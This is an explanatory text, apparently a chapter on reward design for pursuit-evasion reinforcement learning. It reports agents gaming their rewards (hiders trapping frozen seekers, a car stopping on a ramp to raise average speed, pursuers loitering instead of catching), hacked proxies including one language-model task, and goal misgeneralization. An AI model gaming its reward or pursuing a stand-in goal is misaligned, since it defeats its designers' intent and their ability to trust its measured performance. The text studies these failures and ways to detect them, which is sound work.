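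This tactic would work even with perfect physics, and it protects the food, so it is good play by the game's score. Its only fault is that it doesn't produce the large fort the designers wanted but never specified. It was possible because the rules froze the seekers but still let the hiders push them.

Hiders already lost a point per step for getting too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. Baker and colleagues tried other versions of this penalty, and the trap appeared in all of them:

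| Penalty for being near the wall | Training samples before the trap appeared | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | one hider stays in the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | the hiders leave before closing the trap |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion | the hiders stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box |

The penalty discouraged the hiders from standing in certain places, but they learned to trap the seekers from elsewhere. Anchoring the seekers during the preparation phase would have prevented the trap directly.

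### When the evader simply flees

The hider that ran away forever is an example of a general problem with rewarding an evader for distance. If a designer gives the evader the opposite of the pursuer's distance penalty, it earns $k\,d$ at every step for being $d$ metres away. In open space, an evader at least as fast as its pursuer can fly away in a straight line without the pursuer ever getting closer, and every extra metre of distance raises its reward.

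Once the evader is out of sight, the pursuer learns very little, because its observations contain no useful information about the evader and none of its actions makes a catch more likely. The evader has no reason to learn to dodge, and both continue training without competing.

In *AD-VAT*, Zhong and colleagues (2019) addressed this in active tracking by training the target as an opponent with a "partial zero-sum" reward. Near the tracker, the target gains exactly what the tracker loses. Farther away, it receives an additional penalty, so it can't profit by simply leaving.

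Such a penalty has to be larger than the target's reward for moving away. Suppose the target gains 0.2 points per step for each metre by which it exceeds the tracker's preferred distance, but also loses 0.5 points for each metre beyond 5 metres. Each metre past that limit then brings a net loss of 0.3 points. The target therefore does best at around 5 metres, where it is hard to follow but still close enough to give the tracker useful practice. If the penalty were below 0.2 points per metre, the target would still gain by leaving.

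In two- and three-dimensional environments, this kind of training converged faster and produced more robust trackers. The method also provided the target with information about the tracker, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reward.

A follow-up returned to fully opposite rewards. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Distraction-Robust Active Visual Tracking*, used

$$r_{\text{tracker}} = 1 - \frac{|\rho-\rho^*|}{\rho_{\max}} - \frac{|\theta-\theta^*|}{\theta_{\max}}, \qquad r_{\text{target}} = -\,r_{\text{tracker}},$$

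where $\rho$ and $\theta$ are the target's distance and angle from the tracker, and the starred values are the desired ones. This may have worked because the agents first trained with each other's exact positions, so a distant target didn't disappear from the tracker's input. A second tracker then learned from images by imitating the first.

The game also included distractors, which looked like the target and were supposed to confuse the tracker visually. They shared the target's reward but lost points for being far from the place where the tracker was meant to keep its target. Without a penalty for collisions, they surrounded the tracker and physically blocked it instead, so Zhong and colleagues deducted a point from any agent that collided.

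### A boundary with a price

Another remedy is to penalize the evader for leaving a fixed area. Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, a standard game in the multi-agent particle environment, does this so that its prey "don't run to infinity". Three slower predators chase one faster prey. Each collision gives the predators 10 points and costs the prey 10, and the game continues afterwards. The prey also pays a boundary penalty that depends on its distance $x$ from the centre along an axis:

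$$b(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < 0.9 \\ 10\,(x-0.9) & 0.9 \le x < 1 \\ \min\left(e^{2x-2},\ 10\right) & x \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

The penalty is 0.5 points per step at 0.95, 1 at the edge, 2.7 at 1.5 and 7.4 at 2. It reaches its maximum of 10, the same as the penalty for a collision, at about 2.15.

The penalty starts just inside the edge, so the prey begins losing reward before it leaves. This discourages leaving but doesn't prevent it. At 1.5, the prey loses as much per step as it would from about one collision every four steps. If it expects to be hit more often than that inside, and the predators don't follow it out, leaving is the better policy. A designer who adds predators or makes them faster may therefore need to raise the boundary penalty too.

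### How drone designers changed the rewards

Three recent projects trained both pursuer and evader with realistic quadrotor flight, in closed arenas without obstacles. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained one pursuer with a rigid net against one evader. Gavin and Bronz extended this to three pursuers. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues also trained one pursuer against one evader.

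| Part of the reward | Sánchez Roncero and colleagues | Gavin and colleagues, one pursuer | Gavin and Bronz, three pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evader's regular reward | 0.025 per step survived | 0.001 per metre of distance per step | 0.04 per step survived |
| Catch | up to +10 for the pursuer, −10 for the evader | ±10 | ±10 |
| Leaving the arena | −10 | −30 | −30 |
| Opponent leaves the arena | no reward | no reward | no reward |
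| Evader near the edge | no extra penalty | penalty that grows towards the edge | penalty that grows towards the edge |
| Contact or a fast approach | smaller capture bonus above 1.5 m/s | 0.1 per step of body contact | 0.1 per step of contact between pursuer and evader |

Only the first interception project rewards the evader for distance, and the reward is small. An evader 20 metres away earns 0.02 points a step. With the project's discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to at most 2 points, however long the episode lasts, compared with 10 for avoiding capture. The other two projects reward survival instead, so an evader gains nothing by staying farther away than it needs to survive.

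### Hiding beside the wall

A closed arena stops the evader from fleeing forever, but the evader can use its walls for protection. Gavin and colleagues found that their evader quickly learned to fly close to the walls because the pursuer avoided them.

Their coefficients show why. The pursuer gets 10 points for a catch and loses 30 for leaving the arena. If a lunge beside the wall must end in one or the other, the pursuer gains on average only when

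$$10p - 30(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > 0.75,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a catch. The penalty that teaches the pursuer to fly safely therefore also protects an evader near the wall.

The designers added a buffer zone along each wall and penalized only the evader for entering it. In a 40 by 40 by 14 metre arena, this kept the evader to a central volume of 20 by 20 by 4 metres and left the pursuer room to overshoot.

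The three-pursuer project used the same fix, and its pursuers learned to exploit it. They split up, pushed the evader towards the edge of its permitted volume and blocked its ways out. They then anticipated that it would turn back at the edge to avoid its boundary penalty. The evader had earlier protected itself by exploiting the pursuer's boundary penalty.

This is good coordination within the simulated game, but a real intruder would face no such penalty and could fly straight through the imaginary edge. Gavin and Bronz acknowledge that confining the evader is a strong assumption and suggest that it may also explain why their pursuers rarely encircled the evader. Testing the pursuers against an evader without the penalty would show how much they depend on it.

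### Winning because the opponent crashes

If an agent earns points when its opponent crashes, it can learn to provoke crashes instead of chasing or dodging. All three projects therefore give no reward for an opponent's crash. But an evader may still benefit when a pursuer crashes, because the crash ends the episode.

Suppose the evader would lose 6 more points on average because it will probably be caught. If the pursuer crashes and the learner counts the rest of the episode as zero, the evader avoids that loss, so the crash is worth 6 points to it even without a bonus.

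Sánchez Roncero and colleagues fix this with the rule that Pardo and colleagues recommend for artificial time limits. When the opponent leaves the arena, the learner adds the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. That estimate is −6 in the example, so the evader gains nothing from the crash. When an agent itself leaves the arena, the episode does end for that agent, and it receives the full penalty.

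Crashes still matter when researchers count victories. Gavin and colleagues count an episode as an evasion if the evader lasts ten seconds or the pursuer crashes. They ran 10,000 episodes for each pairing, with these results in the large arena:

| Pursuer against the learned evader | Caught | Ran out of time | Pursuer crashed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers straight at the evader | 24.6% | 1.1% | 73.5% |
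| Proportional navigation, adapted for drones | 49.2% | 20.2% | 27.1% |
| Learned pursuer | 66.5% | 14.7% | 17.2% |

Proportional navigation is a missile guidance method that steers to intercept a moving target. Against the simplest pursuer, almost all the evader's wins came from the pursuer crashing. The evader had not trained against that pursuer, so it can't have learned to exploit its particular weaknesses, and that pursuer's simple rule ignores the walls anyway. Even against the learned pursuer, more than half of the evader's wins came from crashes. An evasion rate alone would make this evader look better at surviving a chase than it is.

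### Catching too hard

To discourage head-on collisions, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues shrink the pursuer's capture bonus by the factor

$$\beta = e^{-3\max(0,\ v-1.5)},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The pursuer gets the full 10 points at any speed up to 1.5 metres per second, 2.2 points at 2 metres per second and 0.5 at 2.5.

The evader still loses the full 10 points, whatever the speed at capture. This fixed loss removes an incentive for dangerous flying. If the evader's rewards were exactly opposite to the pursuer's, it could cut its loss to 0.5 points by flying at the pursuer and colliding head-on at 2.5 metres per second.

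In 24 logged captures on real drones, the median closing speed was 0.73 metres per second and the highest was 1.68. The factor favours moderate approaches like these, but without a comparison to a pursuer trained on the plain bonus, the captures don't show how much the factor helped.

Gavin and colleagues penalize body contact lightly and let the episode continue, so that the drones can gradually learn to avoid collisions while still learning to chase. For collisions between teammates, however, Gavin and Bronz found that small penalties slowed the pursuers in learning to spread out, so they ended the episode and deducted 10 points instead.

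### Forgetting the easy opponents

Even with better rewards, an agent can specialize in its latest opponent. Gavin and colleagues' learned pursuer caught the learned evader more often than either rule-based pursuer did. In the large arena, however, it caught a hovering target in only 20.7% of episodes, while steering straight at the target succeeded every time. The learned pursuer had probably seldom met a motionless evader in training, and it had no memory with which to detect that the target was staying still.

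A common remedy is to save earlier opponents and keep training against them. In Gavin and Bronz's method, the learner plays half of its episodes against the latest opponent and the rest against old ones drawn from a pool, weighted by $(1-s)^2$, where $s$ is the learner's score against that opponent. An opponent it scores 0.5 against gets 25 times the weight of one it scores 0.9 against. An evader that crashes counts as beaten, so pursuers rarely train against evaders that can't fly.

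The next table gives catch rates for three pursuer teams. The evaders in the second and third columns trained the same way as the teams in the second and third rows.

| How the pursuers trained | Rule-based evader | Evader trained against the latest pursuers | Evader trained against the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a fixed rule | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Against the latest evader | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
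| Against the pool | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The pool-trained pursuers had an advantage in the last column because they had trained against earlier versions of that evader. But they also did best against the other two evaders, which they had not trained against.

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues found a similar pattern with one pursuer. They scored each method by the lower of its two win rates, as pursuer and as evader, so a method couldn't score well by mastering only one role. Training against the latest opponent scored 0.27 on average over three runs, drawing opponents equally from a pool scored 0.40, and favouring difficult opponents scored 0.59. An opponent leaving the arena counts as a win in these scores, though it earns no reward in training. On real drones, the pursuer trained with the best method made 27 captures in 31 flights.

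That method also had trouble with hovering targets in simulation. Its pool combined hovering, circling and figure-eight evaders into one entry with a shared difficulty score. As the pursuer got better at catching the moving ones, the whole entry looked easy, so the pursuer met fewer hovering targets. When the researchers gave hovering its own entry in three more runs, the pursuer caught hovering targets reliably again.

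## Adding the terms together, and when the sum can be gamed

An agent trained against a varied pool of opponents still receives its reward as a single number per step. Designers calculate that number by multiplying each term by a weight and adding the results. The choice of weights can determine which of several very different behaviours earns the most reward.

### How the weights pick a behaviour

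Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Decision Making for UAV Cooperative Pursuit-Evasion Game with Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical sum. Their simulated drones try to get behind an opponent, as in a dogfight. At every step without an interception, a collision or an exit from the airspace, the pursuer receives

$$r_t = w_1 r_p + w_2 r_d + w_3 r_v.$$

| Term | Formula | Highest when the pursuer |
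|---|---|---|
| Angle, $r_p$ | $1 - (\alpha_U + \alpha_T)/2\pi$ | points at the target from directly behind it |
| Distance, $r_d$ | $\exp(-\lvert d - 800\rvert / d_0)$ | is 800 metres away |
| Speed, $r_v$ | $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} / V_{\max}$ | flies straight at the target at top speed |

Here $\alpha_U$ is the angle between the pursuer's heading and the line to the target, $\alpha_T$ is the angle between the target's heading and the same line, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector along that line. An interception requires a distance under 800 metres, $\alpha_U$ under 5 degrees and $\alpha_T$ under 90 degrees, so it has to come from behind the target.

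Zhao and colleagues don't publish the weights or the constant $d_0$. The next table compares the reward for one step in three positions, with $d_0$ assumed to be 1,000 metres.

| Weights (angle, distance, speed) | 1,800 m behind the target, at half of top speed | 1,800 m in front, rushing at it at top speed | 800 m to the side, flying parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **0.77** | 0.57 | 0.50 |
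| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | **0.70** |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.57 | **0.77** | 0.30 |

Each set of weights favours a different position, and only the first position leads directly to an interception. The second set is probably the riskiest, because a drone could fly beside its target for a whole episode, whereas a head-on rush lasts only seconds.

Equal weights wouldn't give the terms equal influence, because the speed term ranges from −1 to 1 and the other two only from 0 to 1. Speed could move the total twice as far as either of the others.

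Zhao and colleagues also trained a bait drone to lure the opponent away from its teammates. They dropped the speed term, increased the preferred distance to 1,500 metres, and rewarded a particular angle to the opponent. The bait used the same network design as the pursuer but learned to stay in front of the opponent.

The sum also has to stay small next to the reward for an interception, which Zhao and colleagues set to 2 in their tests. Their discount factor is 0.95, so by the earlier formula for loitering, delaying interception gives a higher return once the per-step reward exceeds $2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$. With the first set of weights, a pursuer that trails its target at 850 metres earns about 0.9 points a step. Over a long episode, this adds up to nearly 18 points after discounting, so the best policy would be to never intercept.

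The pursuers did intercept, so the real weights may be much smaller, or the learner may not have found the higher-reward behaviour. Two pursuers caught a single opponent in 26% of one-minute tests and 89% of five-minute tests, and the rest were standoffs. The slow captures could result from loitering or from an opponent that is good at dodging.

### Eight rewards for a game of tag

*Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Tag*, a one-person project, compares whole reward sums rather than single terms. A seeker chases a hider that is 15% faster around a 30-by-30 arena with four obstacles and a central safe zone. An episode lasts 200 steps, or ten seconds. The seeker gets 10 points for a tag and loses 10 if time runs out. The hider loses 10 if tagged and gets 6 for lasting to the end.

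The author added eight different sets of per-step rewards, called presets:

| Preset | Seeker | Hider |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | nothing | nothing |
| Baseline | small time penalty | survival bonus |
| Pursuit | larger time penalty, progress term | survival bonus |
| Active | small time penalty, progress term | survival, retreat, distance and speed bonuses, wall penalty |
| Both | as in Pursuit | as in Active |
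| Escalating | time penalty that doubles by the end, progress term | survival and distance bonuses |
| Coverage | small time penalty, progress term, bonus for each new part of the arena | survival and distance bonuses, the same coverage bonus |
| Kitchen Sink | all of the above, with a growing time penalty | all of the above |

The author trained agents on each preset with two algorithms, PPO and SAC, for 5 million steps and with three random seeds. PPO learns only from its latest batch of experience. SAC also reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for keeping its actions random. The author then played the seekers from all 16 combinations against all 16 hiders, with 20 episodes for each of the 256 pairings.

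The best seeker, trained with SAC on the Escalating preset, won 64% of its games, while the seeker trained with PPO on Kitchen Sink, the preset with every term, won 60%. Each figure averages 320 episodes, so chance could easily account for the 4-point gap. The Sparse preset produced the weakest agents in both roles with PPO, at 7% each, but with SAC it produced the hider that was hardest to catch, with 87% survival.

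The author attributes the Kitchen Sink's mediocre results to the coverage bonus, which draws the two agents away from each other. But given the coefficients, the bonus is probably too small to have this effect on the best policy. A seeker that moves 5 units straight towards the hider earns 1 point from the progress term and at most about 0.05 for entering a new cell. In a whole episode it can travel 80 units and visit perhaps 20 cells, for a total coverage bonus of about 1 point, compared with 10 points for a tag.

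The bonus could still distract a learner early on, especially because the agents can't observe which cells they have already visited. The Both preset is nearly the same as Kitchen Sink without the coverage bonus, so comparing the two would come closest to testing this. The author's discussion doesn't include that comparison.

The Sparse hider trained with PPO camped in a corner, probably because it trained against a seeker so poor that this was good enough. The author calls the behaviour technically optimal because it maximises distance, but the Sparse formula gives no reward for distance, and the hider survived only 7% of its games.

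The author also describes the Escalating seeker as growing more aggressive when time runs short. But the 87 numbers that each agent observes don't include the time, and its network has no memory, so the seeker could judge how late it was only from indirect clues, such as whether the hider had used up its protection in the safe zone.

Presets that reward distance give hiders a reason to back into corners. In the Active preset, a hider gains at most 0.019 points a step by backing into a corner from a spot 2 units from both walls, and the wall penalty of 0.020 there barely offsets this. If the designer raised the distance bonus by a tenth, the gain could exceed the penalty, and only the speed bonus of 0.005 would still discourage camping.

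Across the presets, SAC hiders survived 65 to 87% of the time and PPO hiders 7 to 45%. *AI Plays Tag*, the project's home page, concludes that the choice of algorithm mattered more than the reward. The author first attributed SAC's advantage to its bonus for randomness, which acts like another shaping term. A follow-up, *Entropy Temperature Ablation*, found that keeping this bonus fixed destroyed learning. Standard SAC shrinks the bonus automatically, and the bonus fell almost to zero within the first tenth of training, so the author now attributes the advantage to a short burst of early exploration.

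SAC also learns more from each recorded step, so PPO might narrow the gap with longer training. These results come from one small game, and three seeds are few for agents whose results vary so much.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it could be harmful to improve a policy by the proxy's measure. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

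$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, a switch from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the objective.

Suppose the proxy is the number of steps with the target in view, the objective is a catch, and a pursuer has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Steps in view | Catches a slow target | Catches a fast target |
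|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders about | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Rushes at the target | 50 | 60% | 50% |
| Stalks it, then lunges | 90 | 80% | 30% |

When the target is slow, the policies rank in the same order in both columns, so the proxy is unhackable. When the target is fast, stalking gives more time in view than rushing but fewer catches, so the same proxy is hackable.

The agreement in the slow case is also fragile. A pursuer that chooses at random before each episode, stalking 60% of the time and wandering 40%, averages 58 steps in view and catches the target 48% of the time. It scores higher than rushing on the proxy but lower on the objective, so adding this one mixed policy makes the proxy hackable.

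Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens if the agent may choose its actions at random in any proportions. A proxy can then be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the objective does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies alike. The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each policy is a point with these visit counts as its coordinates, and each reward is a direction in the same space. If two rewards point in different directions, a small step can go forward along one and backward along the other, and with every random mixture available there is always a policy at the end of that step.

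It doesn't help to consider only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic. Both sets still contain enough mixtures for the proof to work.

Potential-based shaping passes the test because it subtracts the same amount from every policy's return. A per-step visibility reward fails it at any weight. If a catch earns 10 points and each step with the target in view earns 0.02, a pursuer that watches its target for 100 steps without catching it earns 2 points, while one that rarely sees its target but catches it 1% of the time earns little more than 0.1 on average.

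The best policy under that reward may still be to catch the target quickly. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition also covers harmless disagreements between the proxy and the objective. For example, a policy may do well on the objective but badly on the proxy, and training on the proxy is unlikely to find it.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite list of policies. In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts each as 1 never reverses a preference. If the third room is worth 3, it outweighs the other two together, but the proxy ranks cleaning those two above cleaning the third. A designer can therefore get the weights somewhat wrong without harm, as long as the error doesn't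 reverse the ranking of any two combinations.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this second theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them in the same order as the objective, reverse the order or rank them equally, and none of these gives an informative proxy that differs from the objective and can't be gamed. The paper also extends the theory to agents that train inside a learned model of the world. The impossibility result carries over, but the reassuring result for finite lists does not.

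### Abler agents and longer training

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit such disagreements more. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained networks of very different sizes on each.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. A car controlled by a small network merged onto the highway, but one controlled by a larger network stopped permanently on the ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down.

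Wrong weights did less damage than wrong measures. Four of the proxies had the right terms in the wrong proportions, and the true reward fell as networks grew under only one of them. It fell under four of the other five, which measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing in only one place. This count may understate the damage from wrong weights, since the true reward under a second misweighted proxy, in the Atari game, fell with longer training.

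An agent's capability depends on how finely it can control its actions as well as on network size. When Pan and colleagues let a car set its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward dropped. A pursuit reward that is safe with a slow controller may therefore need rechecking when the drone gets a faster one.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for cases where the true reward rises and then falls as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. They built many small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and made proxies by blending the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

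Their explanation again treats policies as points. The achievable visit counts form a solid shape with flat sides. Training moves a policy through the shape in the proxy's direction, which at first also raises the true reward if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's. When the policy reaches a side, it moves along the side in whichever direction still increases the proxy, and this can lower the true reward.

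A seeker that earns points for visibility would first learn to find the target, which brings more time in view and more catches. Once it finds the target quickly every time, it can get more time in view only by delaying the catch.

Karwowski and colleagues also found that the effect was milder in agents that discount later rewards more heavily. That fits the earlier result that raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the incentive to loiter. But they used exact planning in tiny environments with partly random rewards, so 19.3% isn't an estimate for pursuit drones. Their early-stopping method prevented the fall in every case, but lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average.

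### Proxies that work only under ordinary behaviour

Nearly every practical reward is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' standard, so the label doesn't help a designer choose between two of them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes the looser definition from the opening section, which compares the trained policy with a reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

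A correlation of about 0.15 between visibility and catching is enough. An ordinary pursuer would show that correlation if it had its target in view at 30% of steps and made a catch at 1% of steps, always with the target in view. A pursuer that only watches has the target in view at every step and never catches it, so the designer can't infer anything about it from the correlation in the ordinary pursuer.

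Whether a policy counts as reward hacking also depends on the reference policy it is compared with. In the table of three policies, stalking keeps the target in view the longest and catches a fast target 30% of the time. This is reward hacking if the reference policy rushes at the target, but an improvement if the reference policy wanders.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition on five tasks, three of them taken from Pan and colleagues' study. In each one the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible reference policy, and in each one training on the proxy alone ended below that policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. (The fifth task, a language model, fell from 16.4 to 9.2.)

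| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in thousands | −2.3 | −57.4 | −0.9 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin dosing, in thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.5 |

The tomato task is a small visibility problem. The proxy rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

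These tasks were already known for reward hacking, so they show that the definition fits established cases, but not how common such cases are. Researchers also choose which reward counts as "true". For insulin dosing, Pan and colleagues treated cost as the objective and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues prioritized health in the true reward and cost in the proxy.

Monitoring the correlation between the proxy reward and the objective may not reveal that an agent is exploiting the proxy. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation across episodes of trained agents and found it still strongly positive in most cases, including some where the agents were exploiting the proxy. The correlation can stay high across one policy's episodes even when a different policy would do far better on the objective. For example, an agent that stalks its target may well make more catches in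 chases where it keeps the target in view longer, but still catch fast targets less often than an agent that rushes.

### Does every added term add an exploit?

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, argues that each extra shaping term gives the agent something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom.

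Many failures in pursuit and navigation come from terms added to the reward for the final result. The bicycle circled because of an approach bonus, and the wolf in the sheep game ran into a rock because of a time penalty. Neither behavior would have increased the agent's reward if only the final result had been rewarded.

The number of terms in a reward is a poor guide to whether it can be gamed. Adding ten potential-based terms does not change which policy is best, while a visibility reward can sometimes be gamed on its own. Adding a term can also remove an exploit. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, hiders rewarded only for staying hidden ran away with boxes, and an added penalty was needed to keep them in the arena. In Pan and colleagues' pandemic task, the faulty proxy reward left out political cost, and larger networks exploited the omission.

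A sparse reward can have a flaw of its own, too, as when a head-on collision counts as a catch.

The other half of the comparison is whether a sparse reward teaches anything, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge as its weakness. The results so far are mixed:

| Experiment | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lava grid, 7×7 view (learning score) | 0.56 | 0.84 with path distance |
| Wall grid, 5×5 view (learning score) | 0.94 | 0.65 with path distance |
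| Tag with PPO, seeker's wins | 7% | 60% with all terms |
| Tag with SAC, hider's survival | 87%, the highest | at least 65% |

Whether a sparse reward is enough seems to depend on how often the learner succeeds by accident and how widely it explores. The seeker trained with PPO on a sparse reward hardly gamed it, but the seeker was useless. If the designer has to add shaping before the agent learns at all, starting from a sparse reward that can't be hacked is no protection.

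The survey's warning holds up better if it is limited to terms that an agent can collect repeatedly without finishing the task. Even for these, the size of the sum matters more than the number of terms. Five such terms of 0.01 a step carry the same risk as one of 0.05 if the agent can collect them all in the same place.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained points for each correct sphere and lost points for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow it.

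The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it too, still steering skilfully around obstacles, and kept losing points even though its observations included its recent rewards. The reward function never gave points for following anyone, but in training, following the partner led to the same actions as visiting the spheres in the right order.

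Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They contrast this with a loss of ability, as when they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map, pursuing nothing.

The reward itself helps to tell this failure from the two that came up earlier:

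| What went wrong | Score during training, compared with the intended behaviour | Where the failure appears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is at fault | higher | in training | boat circling for targets |
| The learner is stuck | lower | in training | maze agent in its corridor |
| The agent learned a stand-in goal | about the same | in new situations | agent that followed its partner |

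*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the same agent may train on a faulty reward and then also carry the wrong goal into new situations.

In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, monsters chased an agent around a grid. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but each one destroyed the next monster that ran into the agent. Agents trained on 25-step episodes faced monsters nearly all the time and learned to gather shields. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen the grid without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

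*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows formally that a policy with the wrong goal can still be almost the best by average reward if situations where the two goals call for different behavior are rare enough in training. Suppose the goals differ in this way in one episode in a thousand, and a policy with the wrong goal earns nothing in that episode. If every episode offers the same return, the agent loses only 0.1% of its average return, a difference that training noise can easily hide.

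Researchers can't yet reliably predict which stand-in goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this by training agents to seek one object, or two objects one after the other, and then counting how often they choose each object when both are present.

Gavin and colleagues' interceptor did well against a fleeing evader but badly against a hovering one, which may be an example of goal misgeneralization in pursuit. It might have learned to fly to where a fleeing drone would be next, which in training worked as well as flying to the drone. Or it might lack the ability to approach a stationary drone. By Shah and colleagues' definition, it has that ability if a little extra training on hovering targets is enough to make it catch them.

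## Testing and repairing a shaped reward

A designer can often find a faulty reward before training an agent, whereas a stand-in goal shows up only in new situations. The reward is a formula, so the designer can use it to score any behaviour they can describe, whether or not an agent has learned it.

### Scoring behaviour before training

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks and tried them on published rewards for self-driving cars. One check needs only two trajectories (complete records of an episode) whose ranking people would agree on. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate the total reward for both cars under nine of the published rewards, and seven scored the crash higher.

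The next table applies this check to the pursuit drone of Louette and colleagues. The drone starts every trajectory 3 metres from the evader and flies at 1.4 metres per second when it closes in. The evader is in the centre of the image whenever it is visible, and the calculations omit the small penalty for control effort. The last column uses the walled arena's discount factor of 0.999.

| Trajectory | Approach | Visibility | Time | Ending | Total | Discounted total |
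|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches at step 50 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | +10 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Watches from 1 m, catches at step 249 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 | +10 | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| Watches from 1 m until time runs out | 0.4 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Circles in and out between 1 m and 0.3 m, evader in view half the time | 0.4 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Waits out of sight | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
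| Hits the wall at step 25 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 | −9.8 |

The late catch wrongly outscores the quick one, as in the earlier comparison for the walled arena. The rest of the ranking is sensible, since both catches score higher than every trajectory without a catch and the crash scores lowest.

The same trajectories would expose a worse approach term, one that rewarded approaching but subtracted nothing for retreating. The circling drone would then earn about 1.2 points each time it closed in. It has time for nine approaches, which would raise its undiscounted total from 1.9 to 13.1, just above the total for the quick catch.

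Knox and colleagues suggest a variant for agents that have already learned an odd behavior. The designer scores a trajectory that shows the behavior, edits it as little as possible to remove the behavior, and scores it again. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

### How much risk a reward accepts

The two driving rewards that passed the crash test failed a stricter one. For each reward, Knox and colleagues calculated the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked score the same:

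$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here $G$ is the total reward of a trajectory. They converted $p$ into kilometres per crash and compared it with accident figures for American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

For the pursuit drone, an attack ends in a catch worth 12.2 points or a crash worth −9.8, and hiding is worth −0.9, so attacking is better once it succeeds about 40% of the time. That may be fine in a simulator, but a designer who accepts at most one crash in twenty attacks on real hardware would need a crash penalty of around 250 points instead of 10.

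The usual objection to such a penalty is that it teaches an unskilled agent to stop moving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they consider it a training problem to be solved with a better starting policy or temporary shaping, and don't think it justifies a permanent reward that tolerates crashes.

### What goes wrong with trial and error

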